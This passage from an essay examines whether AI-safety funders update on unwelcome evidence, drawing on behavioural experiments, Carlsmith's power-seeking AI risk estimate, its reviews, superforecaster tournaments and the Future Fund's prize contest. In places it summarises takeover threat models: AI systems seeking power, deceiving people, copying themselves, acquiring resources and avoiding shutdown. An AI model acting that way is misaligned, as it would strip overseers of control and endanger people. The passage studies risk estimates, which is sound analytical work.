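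### Higher stakes and fading memories

One objection is that a dollar is too little to make anyone think hard. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues offered 1,236 university students in Nairobi up to $130, more than a month's income for most of them, and compared the results with those for a standard laboratory payment of $1.30. The tasks measured four well-known reasoning errors. One task describes a breast cancer screening in which 1% of the women have the disease. The test detects 80% of cancers but also gives a false alarm for 9.6% of healthy women. A woman who tests positive has only a 7.8% chance of having cancer, because there are so many more healthy women. People typically give a far higher figure.

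Students spent about 40% longer on the questions when a month's income was at stake, but did hardly any better. Error rates stayed between 40% and 90%. The only significant improvement came on a short test in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. A panel of 68 researchers had predicted that standard payments would improve performance by 25% over no payment, and that very high stakes would improve it by another 25%.

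Nobody has an emotional stake in the cancer question, so the experiment is little evidence about motivated reasoning. But the accuracy argument also suggests that funders who want true estimates will tend to get them, and on these tasks people who badly wanted the right answer still failed because they lacked a method. A funder reading a critique of AI risk faces much the same calculation as the students. It has to ask how likely it would be to see such a critique if the danger were large, and how likely if it were small. Unlike the students, it can hire people who know how to do this, which probably helps more than raising the stakes.

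Even when people accept bad news at first, its effect on their beliefs can fade. In *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs* (Zimmermann, 2019), participants in Germany took an IQ test and estimated their chance of ranking in the top half of a group of ten. Zimmermann then told each of them whether they had beaten three randomly chosen members of the group. People with the same true rank received better or worse news by luck, so he could separate the effect of the news from the effect of ability. Immediately afterwards, participants adjusted their estimates in the right direction after both good and bad news. A month later, the good news still had its effect, but the confidence of those who had received bad news had largely recovered. They also remembered the news less accurately.

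These participants earned more for accurate estimates and had no partisan reason to misreport their beliefs, so their recovered confidence looks like sincere error. Bad news had a more lasting effect on participants who learned, just after hearing their results, that they would have to estimate their rank again for money in a month. Others, who got no such warning, recalled the news better when the reward for recalling it was much higher, so they had suppressed the memory without losing it.

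A foundation keeps written records, so it is unlikely to forget a critique altogether, but it can still stop consulting it. When a funder receives an unwelcome review, it could easily copy the warning in Zimmermann's experiment by announcing the date on which it will publish its next estimate and explain any difference. Concern for one's own intelligence is probably a stronger motive than attachment to a forecast about AI, although the two may be hard to separate for someone known mainly for that forecast.

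### Who is asking for the explanation

People also take more care when they expect to explain themselves, but only under some conditions. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, a review of the research, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) concluded that accountability encourages self-critical thinking when people learn of it before they form an opinion and do not know what their audience believes. The audience must also be well informed, care about accuracy, and ask how people reached the judgement rather than whether it pleased anyone. People who know the audience's view tend to drift towards it, and those who have already committed themselves tend to look for better defences of what they have said.

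Few of these conditions held when the Future Fund opened its contest. Its staff had already committed themselves in print and in grants, so on this evidence public scrutiny would push them towards defending their position. The outside panel was a sensible precaution because its members had made no such commitment. Open Philanthropy's worldview investigations had one advantage, which was that Carlsmith's team wrote for a thoughtful reader who did not trust them, and it is hard to please such a reader by writing what they want to hear. But the organisation was already funding AI work by then. The best time to seek this sort of accountability is before the first grant, though a funder has the least reason to think it necessary then.

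Analysts may shift towards a donor's view in the same way. Prendergast attributed such conformity to pay, but the accountability experiments found it even when no pay was at stake, so a donor cannot prevent it just by removing bonuses.

### Good money after bad

The best-known experiment on past commitments is Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). He asked 240 business students to play the financial vice-president of a struggling company. Half of them chose which of two divisions should receive $10 million for research. They then read several years of results showing that division either improving or declining, and divided another $20 million between the two. The other students made only the second decision, after reading that somebody else had made the first.

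Students who had picked a division that then declined gave it about $13 million of the new money, while students who had inherited the same failing division gave it a little over $9 million. Both groups could see the case for spending more on research at a struggling division, so that case alone cannot explain the difference of nearly $4 million. The groups differed in whether they were personally responsible for the earlier choice.

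Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993) tried to extend the result in *Escalation Bias*. They gave 365 people similar decisions about advertising and product design, and found little sign of the effect in seven comparisons. The wider literature does support the effect on average. In *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, Sleesman and colleagues (2012) combined about 35 years of studies and found that people were more likely to persist with a failing project when they had sunk more into it, when they were responsible for starting it and when its failure threatened their self-image.

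In the last section's example, a funder's reluctance to accept bad news grew with the total it had already spent. Staw's result suggests that the people who chose to spend the money are the reluctant ones. A new programme director who had not made the original case could therefore read an unwelcome estimate fairly calmly, even at a foundation that had spent billions. Berger, once a sceptic of the AI work, began much like the students in Staw's study who inherited the division, but he has since publicly praised the early bets.

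Staw's students also saw clear evidence of failure in falling sales and profits. Funders of AI safety rarely see anything so definite, and those who want to carry on can find experts who dispute a low estimate of the risk. The experiment may therefore understate how easily past commitments sway decisions when the evidence is ambiguous. But it may also overstate the problem, because the students spent a few minutes dividing money between two divisions, whereas a large funder has colleagues in other programmes who want the money.

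*Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared ways to get people to stop investing in a failing product. Participants invested less if they had set a minimum target beforehand, or if they expected others to assess how they made the decision instead of how it turned out. A funder sets such a target when it states its decision threshold before seeing a critique, which may help the funder as much as the outsiders who judge its response.

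### Whether donors look for evidence

The experiments described so far gave people evidence, but a funder has to look for it, and most donors in experiments don't. Metzger and Günther (2019), in *Making an Impact?*, let laboratory participants buy information before they gave to charity. Only a minority did, and they were more curious about who would receive the aid than about how much good it would do. Jhunjhunwala (2023), in *Searching to avoid regret in charitable giving*, describes an earlier experiment by Null in which donors were also unwilling to pay to learn the social impact of their gifts.

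Jhunjhunwala suspected that donors neglect research because they never find out that they chose badly. She gave 484 students at Ohio State University a chance to win $80, and each decided in advance how much of it to give to one of four charities working in Africa. They could read financial information and reviews of each charity for free. Half the students knew that anyone who donated would see all four charities ranked by quality afterwards. They then repeated the exercise with four new charities.

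In the first round, 16% of the students who expected a ranking looked at all four charities, compared with 9% of the others. In the second round, the figures were 43% and about 10%. Students who expected the ranking also gave to better charities and gave no less in total. Among students who had missed the top charity in the first round, those who said they regretted it went on to examine about one more charity than those who did not. Some of the students may have treated the exercise as a quiz.

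This fits the prediction in Niehaus's model that donors want early information when they cannot avoid later feedback. But warning students that they would be ranked did little in the first round, and most of the change came after they had seen a ranking. Funders of AI safety have never had that experience in their own field, because nobody can rank their past grants by how far each reduced the chance of catastrophe. Funding many causes has a further advantage here, because the funder may have learned from such feedback in another field. For example, staff who have seen a trial show that a promising health programme doesn't work know what it is like to be wrong.

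Donors may neglect evidence for reasons other than protecting a belief. Stehr tested this directly in an online experiment. Participants received $40 and could give to either or both of two projects that supply vitamin A to children. A project cost $4 or $16 and provided 8 or 32 doses, but participants had to estimate the number of doses after briefly seeing a grid of symbols. They slightly overestimated the small number and clearly underestimated the large one. Motivated reasoning would produce this pattern, since someone who makes only the cheaper gift would like to think that it achieves nearly as much as the more expensive one.

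However, the estimates did not improve when Stehr multiplied the reward for accuracy by ten. They were also no different when participants had no donation to make, and so nothing to justify. The bias seems to have been an ordinary error of perception. Asking people for their estimates before they decided did not make the estimates more accurate, but it raised the share of participants who gave to both projects, and so did the most good, by 6 percentage points from 15%. Stehr concluded that people have trouble combining information about cost and impact. A funder that writes down its estimates and calculates what follows from them has less of this trouble, even if the estimates are no better.

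Ordinary donors also differ from the large AI funders in how they judge effectiveness. *The Charity Capacity Curse* (Zhang, Allard and Hardisty, 2025) reports six preregistered studies in which people preferred to give to charities with less professional staff or weaker finances, because they thought those charities needed the help more. The preference weakened when donors considered how their decision would affect the people the charity serves. The paper also cites research in which donors wrongly judged a certainty of saving one life to be more effective than a 10% chance of saving a hundred. Someone who gives to prevent an unlikely catastrophe has already rejected that reasoning, so the finding that ordinary donors ignore evidence of impact is a poor guide to people who took up philanthropy in order to compare impacts. These funders may find it harder to overcome the attraction to need,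 because a high estimate of AI risk also implies that the world badly needs help.

### People who allocate money for a living

Aid officials resemble a foundation's staff more closely. They spend other people's money, are supposed to follow evidence, and rarely suffer if a programme fails. Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019), in *Biased Policy Professionals*, ran experiments on staff of the World Bank and of Britain's Department for International Development. In one, staff read a small table of figures and said which conclusion it supported. For some, the table described a trial of a skin cream, and for others the same figures described minimum wages and poverty. Roughly two thirds answered correctly for the skin cream, but fewer than half did for the minimum wage, where their mistakes matched their political views.

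Staff also showed sunk-cost bias. The more of a hypothetical project's budget they believed had already been spent, the more willing they were to spend the rest, even though the project's prospects had worsened. These were unpaid survey questions, and staff might take more care over a real loan. Still, they had the training and professional duty to be impartial, and their answers to the skin-cream version showed that many of them could read the table. In another experiment, letting staff discuss the problem seemed to reduce some of the biases. Discussion should help most when people start with different views, so an AI safety team that hired everyone for their concern about AI may not gain much from it.

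Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, studied policymakers, practitioners and researchers, many of them at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops. Participants estimated how well a development programme worked, saw the results of an evaluation, and estimated again. They revised their estimates more after better-than-expected results than after worse-than-expected ones. They also paid too little attention to how precise the results were, so a small, noisy study could sway them nearly as much as a large one.

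For an AI funder, the equivalent of a better-than-expected result is evidence that its grants work. A funder that reacted as these policymakers did would become too optimistic about what its grants achieve, as Niehaus's model also suggests, but its estimate of the danger might still be sound. Most evidence about AI catastrophe is very imprecise, and a funder that neglected this could err in either direction, because it would be swayed too easily by a critic's confident estimate of 1% or an ally's confident estimate of 50%.

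Accurate beliefs may also not be enough to correct funding decisions. Stehr describes an experiment by Toma and Bell in which both policymakers and members of the public were too insensitive to impact when they decided what to fund. They were willing to give more to a programme that did twice as much good as another, but less than twice as much. An official could therefore fully accept a lower estimate and still cut the budget by too little. To an observer, this would look the same as refusing to believe the estimate.

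### Paying for an answer nobody has

The payments in these experiments depended on an answer that somebody already had. The government publishes the unemployment rate, fact-checkers had judged the headlines, and Zimmermann had scored the IQ tests. Nobody can pay a forecaster for being right about the chance of an AI catastrophe, because there is no known answer to check the estimate against, and if a catastrophe happened, there might be nobody left to collect the payment.

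People may be more biased when they don't expect to learn the answer. Drobner (2022), in *Motivated Beliefs and Anticipation of Uncertainty Resolution*, gave people partial feedback on how they had done in an IQ test. Those who expected to learn their true rank shortly gave good and bad news about equal weight, while those who did not expect to find out gave more weight to the good news. Like this second group, a funder who thinks about AI risk does not expect to find out whether it is right, and neither do its critics.

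Funders can pay for accuracy on questions that will have an answer soon, such as how an AI system will score on a test next year, but people who are good at those may not be good at judging the chance of extinction. The alternative is to use a panel's judgment in place of a known answer and reward whoever comes closest to the panel's view or does most to change it. That gives entrants a reason to work out what the judges think, and if the funder picks the judges, entrants will start by working out what the funder thinks.

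## Reviews and forecasts of AI risk that funders commissioned

A funder can pay people to criticize its estimate of AI risk, publish their criticism and decide how much to believe it, even though nobody can reward a forecaster for being right about an AI catastrophe. Open Philanthropy did this most thoroughly with an estimate by one of its analysts, Joe Carlsmith. Since 2021, more than thirty people have reviewed that estimate at Open Philanthropy's request or expense, and most of what they wrote is public.

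### Six premises and a 5% estimate

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith examined the worry that power would help capable AI systems achieve almost any goal, so badly designed ones might try to take it from people. He split the argument into six claims about the world by 2070 and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

He thought it 65% likely that people will be able to build AI systems that plan, understand how power works and outdo the best humans at tasks such as scientific research or military strategy, and 80% likely that there will be strong incentives to build them. He then gave a 40% chance that systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than ones that would do so but still look attractive to deploy. If all of that holds, he thought it 65% likely that some deployed systems would seek power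 and cause more than $1 trillion of damage. He gave a 40% chance that this would grow until nearly all of humanity had permanently lost power, and a 95% chance that such a loss would be an existential catastrophe. The six figures multiply to 5.1%.

Carlsmith called the result "highly-unstable" and put his range at 0.1% to 40%. He also said that his views did not represent Open Philanthropy's.

Pressure to confirm a funder's cause could push an estimate of AI risk in either direction. A higher figure makes a stronger case for an AI programme, but a funder that wants to look sober has a reason to keep its figures low. One early reader of Carlsmith's estimate complained that effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do good by evidence and calculation, had a record of publishing estimates of AI risk that were too low. He thought this might be partly because they feared sounding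 alarmist. Carlsmith replied that he had tried not to bias his estimate in either direction.

In May 2022 he reported in a one-sentence note, without giving a reason, that his estimate had risen above 10%.

### The first reviews

Open Philanthropy asked for reviews of the draft. Carlsmith posted ten of them with his replies in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021) in December 2021 and added two more later. He also told readers that an academic economist had reviewed the draft but declined to make the review public in that format.

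The twelve public estimates range from 0.00002%, or one in five million, to more than 77%. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave the highest. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he praised the report as clear and well-reasoned but called its 5% estimate "much too low". The philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest. Seven of the twelve reviewers gave figures below Carlsmith's 5%.

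A funder could use these reviews to justify either lowering or raising a 5% estimate. The median of the twelve estimates is a little under 3%, but a few high estimates bring the average to about 17%. Neither method is clearly wrong, so someone who wanted a particular answer could reach it by choosing how to combine the numbers, and might sincerely believe the choice was technical.

Most reviewers with low estimates thought that people would notice dangerous systems in time or would never build them. Ben Garfinkel, who estimated the risk at 0.4%, suggested that developers might find it easy in practice to select systems that don't seek power. Leopold Aschenbrenner, at 0.5%, expected people to correct failures by using other AI systems and controlling computing hardware, unless AI improved very suddenly or many systems worked together to deceive people for a long time. (He later helped write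 the Future Fund's prize announcement.) David Wallace, at 2%, doubted that the technology would arrive by 2070 and suspected that nobody could build such systems without learning a good deal about how to control their goals.

Several reviewers with high estimates objected to the structure of Carlsmith's argument. If someone gives each of six premises a reasonable-sounding 80%, multiplying them yields only 26%. People who estimate each premise separately may forget that the later ones are more likely if the first three hold. Soares and Daniel Kokotajlo, who put the risk at 65%, both raised this concern. Eli Lifland, at 30%, thought Carlsmith should have asked what has to go right for humanity to become safe. Multiplying the probabilities of those steps would make safety, rather than catastrophe, look unlikely.

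Thorstad's tiny figure does not depend on one extreme answer. He gave only 0.1% to the premise about the difficulty of building safe systems. Replacing that with Carlsmith's 40% raises his total 400-fold, but it is still below 0.01% because he also thought permanent disempowerment very unlikely. He asked for a better argument for instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same useful things, such as resources and protection from being switched off. He later developed this objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), arguing that the leading defences of the idea do not establish a version strong enough to support the case for catastrophe.

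Some of the reviewers worked on AI risk and so had a professional interest in the answer, but a funder looking for approval would hardly have picked people whose estimates differed by a factor of several million. There is less evidence that the reviews changed beliefs. Seven of the ten published in December 2021 gave figures below 5%, but five months later Carlsmith had more than doubled his estimate. He may have had good reasons, since AI was advancing quickly. The one-sentence note doesn't show whether he had weighed the low reviews and found them weak or had simply been more impressed by evidence on the other side.

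### The superforecasters

Superforecasters are people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on short-term questions. They have no particular tie to AI safety, so using them addresses the complaint that a funder's usual reviewers come from its own circle. In 2022, the Future Fund first proposed asking them to review Carlsmith's report. After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy took over the cost through a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment. Open Philanthropy published the contract, though it does not usually publish such agreements.

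Twenty-one superforecasters took part, ten of them with expertise in AI. In September 2022, working alone, they gave a median estimate of 0.3%. They then questioned one another on a shared platform, where other superforecasters added their judgements. By the final round, in May 2023, the median was 1%. Discussion had therefore moved them towards Carlsmith's estimate, though the change in who was forecasting may explain some of the difference.

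| Claim about the world by 2070, given the ones above it | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| People can build capable, planning AI systems | 65% | 80% |
| Strong incentives exist to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% |
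| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the technology itself. Their first three figures multiply to 42%, twice his 21%. But they were less worried about what happens once people deploy such systems. They thought a trillion-dollar failure much less likely, and even after one they gave humanity a 95% chance of avoiding permanent disempowerment, compared with Carlsmith's 60%.

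A funder can learn from this breakdown even if it rejects the total. If the superforecasters are right, most of the safety comes from how governments, companies and users respond to early failures. A funder who believed them might spend more on detecting and containing failures, or might conclude that society will do this well enough without philanthropy.

The six superforecaster figures multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% they gave when estimating the overall risk directly. The gap was even wider in individual answers. One forecaster gave the premises probabilities that multiply to about 0.4%, but estimated the overall risk at 15%. These gaps lend some support to the complaint that splitting the argument into steps produces low numbers, a problem Carlsmith had added a survey question about. But they also mean that nobody should treat the 1% as precise.

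On a separate question, the superforecasters estimated that if artificial general intelligence exists by 2070, there is a 6% chance that loss of control over it will cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its potential by 2200. They gave a 40% chance that it would exist by 2070. Their estimate for the longer period was high enough to matter to a funder with a low decision threshold.

Good Judgment published summaries, and Carlsmith put the individual figures in a public spreadsheet, including those from four forecasters who declined to release their written reviews. Carlsmith edited a few entries after discussing them with Good Judgment. Editing his own critics' data gave him a chance to favour himself, but he explained the changes in enough detail for readers to check them.

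### Why Carlsmith moved only a little

In October 2023 Carlsmith wrote that he had moved his estimate somewhat, but not heavily, towards the superforecasters'. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how far to trust their numbers on long-term questions, where they have less of a track record. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people put the risk lower than he did.

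He himself gave a reason to doubt the first of these. He suggested that most of the dispute concerns how much weight to give considerations everybody already knows, and that successful forecasters may have their greatest advantage in that kind of judgement. Someone can weigh evidence well without being able to explain how. If so, searching the reviews for a new argument is a poor way to find out whether the forecasters are right.

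It is fair to doubt that the superforecasters' record applies to Carlsmith's question, which runs to 2070. In one comparison of superforecasters with other forecasters, the average question stayed open for 214 days. But Carlsmith had no better record on events decades away, and neither did the reviewers who thought his figure too low. This doubt is a reason to treat every estimate as tentative, including one's own, so it does not favour the estimate one started with.

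Carlsmith also thought the last premise was largely philosophical, so he saw less reason to defer to forecasters on it. That is reasonable, since people can agree about what AI systems will do and disagree about whether the outcome would be a catastrophe. However, the premise explains little of the gap. Multiplying the probabilities of the other five premises gives 5.4% for Carlsmith and 0.5% for the superforecasters, which is still a tenfold difference.

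His remaining reason was that he had expected to disagree with the superforecasters, but he accepted that this did not justify leaving his estimate unchanged. If higher numbers from them would have made him more worried, lower numbers had to make him less worried, because his possible later estimates, weighted by their probability, must average to the one he started with. How far his estimate should fall depends on how surprising the low numbers were.

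Suppose Carlsmith held an estimate of 10% and high numbers would have raised it to 14%. If he had thought low numbers 75% likely, seeing them should have lowered his estimate to 8.7%, because 0.75 × 8.7% + 0.25 × 14% is 10%. If he had thought them only 50% likely, his estimate should have fallen to 6%. A small update is therefore defensible for someone who did expect low numbers. Carlsmith believed he would have expected them, but admitted that he had not made a forecast beforehand. People easily persuade themselves afterwards that they expected a result, and a funder could prevent this by asking the analyst to write down his expectations before the reviews arrive.

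He gave no new figure either, so "somewhat" could mean a change too small to affect any grant or one large enough to matter. If he had started from 10% and given the superforecasters' 1% a quarter of the weight, his estimate would have fallen to 7.75%. In the earlier example with square-root returns and *K* at 20, that would cut the best share of the budget for AI from 80% to 71%, or by about $94 million in every $1 billion.

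Carlsmith wrote that a critique his employer commissioned had made him more sceptical of his own reasoning. He also listed other evidence against his conclusions, including that markets and academic economists did not seem to expect explosive growth from AI. An analyst who only wanted to defend his estimate had no need to mention any of this.

### A tournament of experts and superforecasters

Carlsmith's superforecasters were not an unusual group. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, ran an Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Participants forecast threats from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and had incentives both to be accurate and to persuade others. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 people took part and that superforecasters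 and experts were about equally accurate on questions that have since been resolved.

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, experts gave 12% by 2100 and 5% by 2050, while superforecasters gave 2.13% and 0.73%.

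*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of argument. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, said that the superforecasters might know too little about the subject or the experts might be biased towards high estimates. He also warned that researchers do not yet know how to get reliable forecasts of very unlikely events.

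Some readers thought the participants had barely engaged with one another. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many had never properly encountered the arguments about extinction from AI. One participant said there had been hardly any debate in his subgroup. If they were right, a funder could dismiss the low estimates as the first impressions of people who had not studied the subject. Open Philanthropy paid for a second project that tested this explanation.

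### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

In April and May 2023, the institute ran an adversarial collaboration between people sceptical of AI risk and people concerned about it, in which opponents try to state each other's views fairly and agree on evidence that would change their minds. The eleven sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, had all put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%.

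Open Philanthropy's staff recommended the first candidates for the concerned group, and the organisers then searched more widely. The staff also helped choose what the sceptics read beforehand, including a series of essays by Karnofsky on why this may be the most important century in history. Most of the sceptics attended question-and-answer sessions with AI risk experts, one of whom came from Open Philanthropy. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the concerned group.

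If the funder hoped to convert the sceptics, this was a good way to try, but their median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 barely changed, rising from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%. Participants had learned to summarise each other's views well, which makes the sceptics' low estimates harder to dismiss as ignorance. Rosenberg and colleagues considered this moderate evidence against the idea that the two sides had simply misunderstood each other.

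The concerned group's median fell, which was the unwelcome direction, but the fall is less impressive than it looks because it was largely a response to news. Six members lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one cited better knowledge of how often other species had gone extinct after humans arose. Another had moved some probability to scenarios in which AI takes over without killing or ruining humanity, and the last gave no explanation.

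A funder should not average the final figures of 0.12% and 20%. The organisers chose people because they disagreed strongly, and left out those in the middle, who might have been the easiest to persuade. The funder's part in recruitment is a problem if anyone presents the 20% as what experts believe, since the median expert in the larger tournament was far less worried. It is a smaller problem for a study of why two camps disagree.

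The project defined catastrophe narrowly, as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. In a comment on *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt wrote that he thought extremely bad outcomes from AI were perhaps five times as likely as extinction, and that the focus on extinction was potentially misleading. The organisers had also asked about an AI disaster that kills more than 60% of humanity within five years. Under this looser definition, the sceptics' median rose to 1% and the concerned group's to 32%, which narrowed the ratio between the groups but left a wide gap.

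Participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But the median pair of opponents expected the answer to narrow their disagreement only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The sceptics put the chance of such a finding at about 1%, but Karger said that one would raise their estimate of catastrophe roughly tenfold, to about 1%.

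Many sceptics disagreed with the concerned participants more about the timing than about the danger. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically important mental work. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, and the concerned group gave 40%.

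A philanthropist who expects the danger in 2450 rather than 2045 has a good reason to spend on malaria now and leave AI to later generations, who will know more about it. A funder that read only the thousand-year figures would conclude that even sceptics support its work, although the sceptics' forecasts for this century do not make the same case for spending now.

The participants thought that knowing whether their peers would change their minds by 2030 was highly informative. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because people expect trusted peers to change their views only in response to important new information. A funder's staff may reason the same way. If they do, and most of their peers work on AI safety, a lower estimate from an outsider will persuade them less than the same estimate from a colleague.

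### Paying for more forecasts

Open Philanthropy kept supporting the institute after these low estimates were published. Open Philanthropy had backed planning work by Tetlock in 2021, and in December 2022 it recommended $6.3 million over three years (Good Ventures, *Forecasting Research Institute — Science of Forecasting*). In February 2025 it recommended another $10.1 million over three years (Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support*). It also gave $1.07 million for a panel of AI experts and $358,850 to define and forecast warning signs in tests of advanced AI. Including a $75,000 prize for the tournament report and a few other awards, its support totals about $18 million.

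The first large grant came before the institute published its tournament results, so it shows only that the funder was willing to hear them. The 2025 grant is better evidence, because by then Open Philanthropy knew that the institute's superforecasters considered its concern about AI risk this century greatly exaggerated. A funder that punished bad news would have let the support lapse. But the institute also forecasts AI's economic effects, its use in cyberattacks and its progress on technical tests, and these forecasts are useful to a funder that has no intention of leaving the field. The institute's chief executive says that most of its funding has gone to AI-focused forecasting and to automating forecasting. The institute therefore has a reason to hope that AI remains important to donors, even though it gains nothing from any particular estimate of the danger.

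In the expert panel's spring 2026 survey, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), both experts and superforecasters expected AI to affect society more by 2040 than they had nine months earlier. The superforecasters' views shifted about twice as much as the experts'. The superforecasters gave an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2047, which together imply about a 40% chance by 2047. In 2023, Carlsmith's superforecasters had forecast that the chance would not reach 40% until 2070. The definitions and forecasters differed, so the comparison is rough, but superforecasters seem to have moved towards the funder's view of how soon AI will become powerful.

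That does not mean they have accepted its view of the danger. Raising their probability for the first premise from 80% to 100% would raise the product of all six premises only from 0.21% to 0.26%. Earlier arrival might also raise their probabilities for the later premises, since it leaves more years before 2070 for something to go wrong. But 70% of the superforecasters on the panel expected AI to be good for the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 58% of the experts. The panel has also begun to ask about AI-caused catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity, the threshold used in the 2022 tournament. Funders can therefore follow that estimate over time without commissioning a new review.

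Some evidence suggests that the forecasts redirected money within AI. Tournament participants expected AI systems to master most existing tests within a few years, and found that progress on those tests did little to explain their disagreements about risk. The institute's chief executive says Open Philanthropy told his staff that these results played a part in its decision to invite proposals for better tests. He also says the institute has done other research to inform Coefficient Giving's grants, but it shares many details of its influence only with funders, so outsiders have to take part of this record on trust. Coefficient Giving has since closed its separate forecasting fund, so its other programmes will have to decide whether forecasts are worth more to them than their usual grants.

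An AI programme can easily accept better tests of AI, because they are a change within the cause. No comparable evidence links the low estimates to money leaving AI for another cause. Funders may be reluctant to move the money, but they could also believe that even a very small risk justifies action, as some of the sceptics seemed to. One sceptic saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that AI kills 60% of humanity, because both were "too damn high". A funder that agrees with him could accept the superforecasters' 1% estimate and still keep its AI budget.

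## Prize contests for arguments against the funder's view

A funder that commissions a review chooses the reviewer, so it may never hear from the person with the best objection. A prize contest lets anyone submit an objection. It can also offer money for changing the funder's mind, as the Future Fund did when it opened its contest in September 2022.

### What the Future Fund offered

Beckstead and colleagues gave probabilities for three claims about artificial general intelligence (AGI) and promised large prizes for published work that moved those probabilities far enough.

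| Claim | The Fund's estimate | New estimate that would earn $500,000 | New estimate that would earn $1.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, loss of control over it will cause an existential catastrophe | 15% | 7% or 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI will arrive by January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI will arrive by January 2100 | 60% | 30% | None |

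An essay could also win $200,000 as the standard critique of one of these estimates, or as the standard reference on one of the questions, even if it did not change any of the estimates. The Fund guaranteed at least six prizes in all, the smallest worth $15,000. Entrants had three months to submit their essays.

The Fund also tried to protect entrants in case its staff were too reluctant to change their minds. Good Judgment would choose a jury of superforecasters to review entries that readers had nominated or voted up. If the jury thought someone deserved one of the large prizes and the staff disagreed, the Fund would pay that person at least $200,000. The Fund would have paid less this way than by awarding the large prize, but everyone would have seen that independent judges thought it was wrong. The jury would not have seen every entry, and staff did not promise to read them all. One commenter,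 Guy Raveh, pointed out that the experts on the forums where people would vote mostly shared the Fund's views or were more pessimistic.

The thresholds are roughly half or double the Fund's estimates. A critic who persuaded the Fund to lower its estimate from 15% to 10% would have won no large prize, even though that change should move $100 million in every $1 billion in the earlier example with square-root returns and *K* at 20. Beckstead and colleagues explained that large changes would have clearer consequences for their work and be easier to recognise.

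On paper at least, the Fund's lower thresholds were easier to reach than its higher ones. To bring the estimate down from 15% to 7%, an entrant needed evidence about 2.3 times as likely if AGI would be safe as if it would be catastrophic. To raise it to 35%, the evidence had to favour catastrophe by about 3.1 to 1. For the $1.5 million prizes, the ratios were about 6 to 1 for lowering the estimate and 17 to 1 for raising it. The Fund set no upper threshold for AGI by 2100, presumably because it already acted as though AGI would probably arrive this century, so certainty would have changed little.

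The Fund said that these figures would significantly alter its thinking, but not how much money would move or where it would go, so they are not quite decision thresholds. One commenter expected a fall to 7% to change the amount the Fund spent on AI, but doubted that the Fund would leave the field. In the example, a fall to 7% lowers the best AI share from 90% to 66%, which supports his view. A rise to 35% raises it only to 98%, so a funder in that position should care much more about the low figure than the high one.

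### Objections to the Fund's design

Beckstead asked readers to predict why the contest might fail to change the Fund's mind, and many did. Nuño Sempere disliked the all-or-nothing prizes. If two essays together pushed the Fund's estimate past a threshold, only the second might win, and anyone with evidence on both sides had a reason to leave out one side. He wanted the Fund to pay for each essay in proportion to how far it moved the estimate.

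Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that small changes in a funder's beliefs are worth disproportionately little. Suppose a funder splits its money equally between two possibilities, then becomes one percentage point more confident in one of them. It moves 1% of its money, and each dollar it moves does only about 1% more good. A change of ten points moves ten times as much money and improves the use of each dollar ten times as much, so it is worth about a hundred times as much. This supports the Fund's preference for large changes, but Sempere's point about one-sided essays still holds, because the Fund had given entrants a reason to write like advocates and had to work out for itself what they had omitted.

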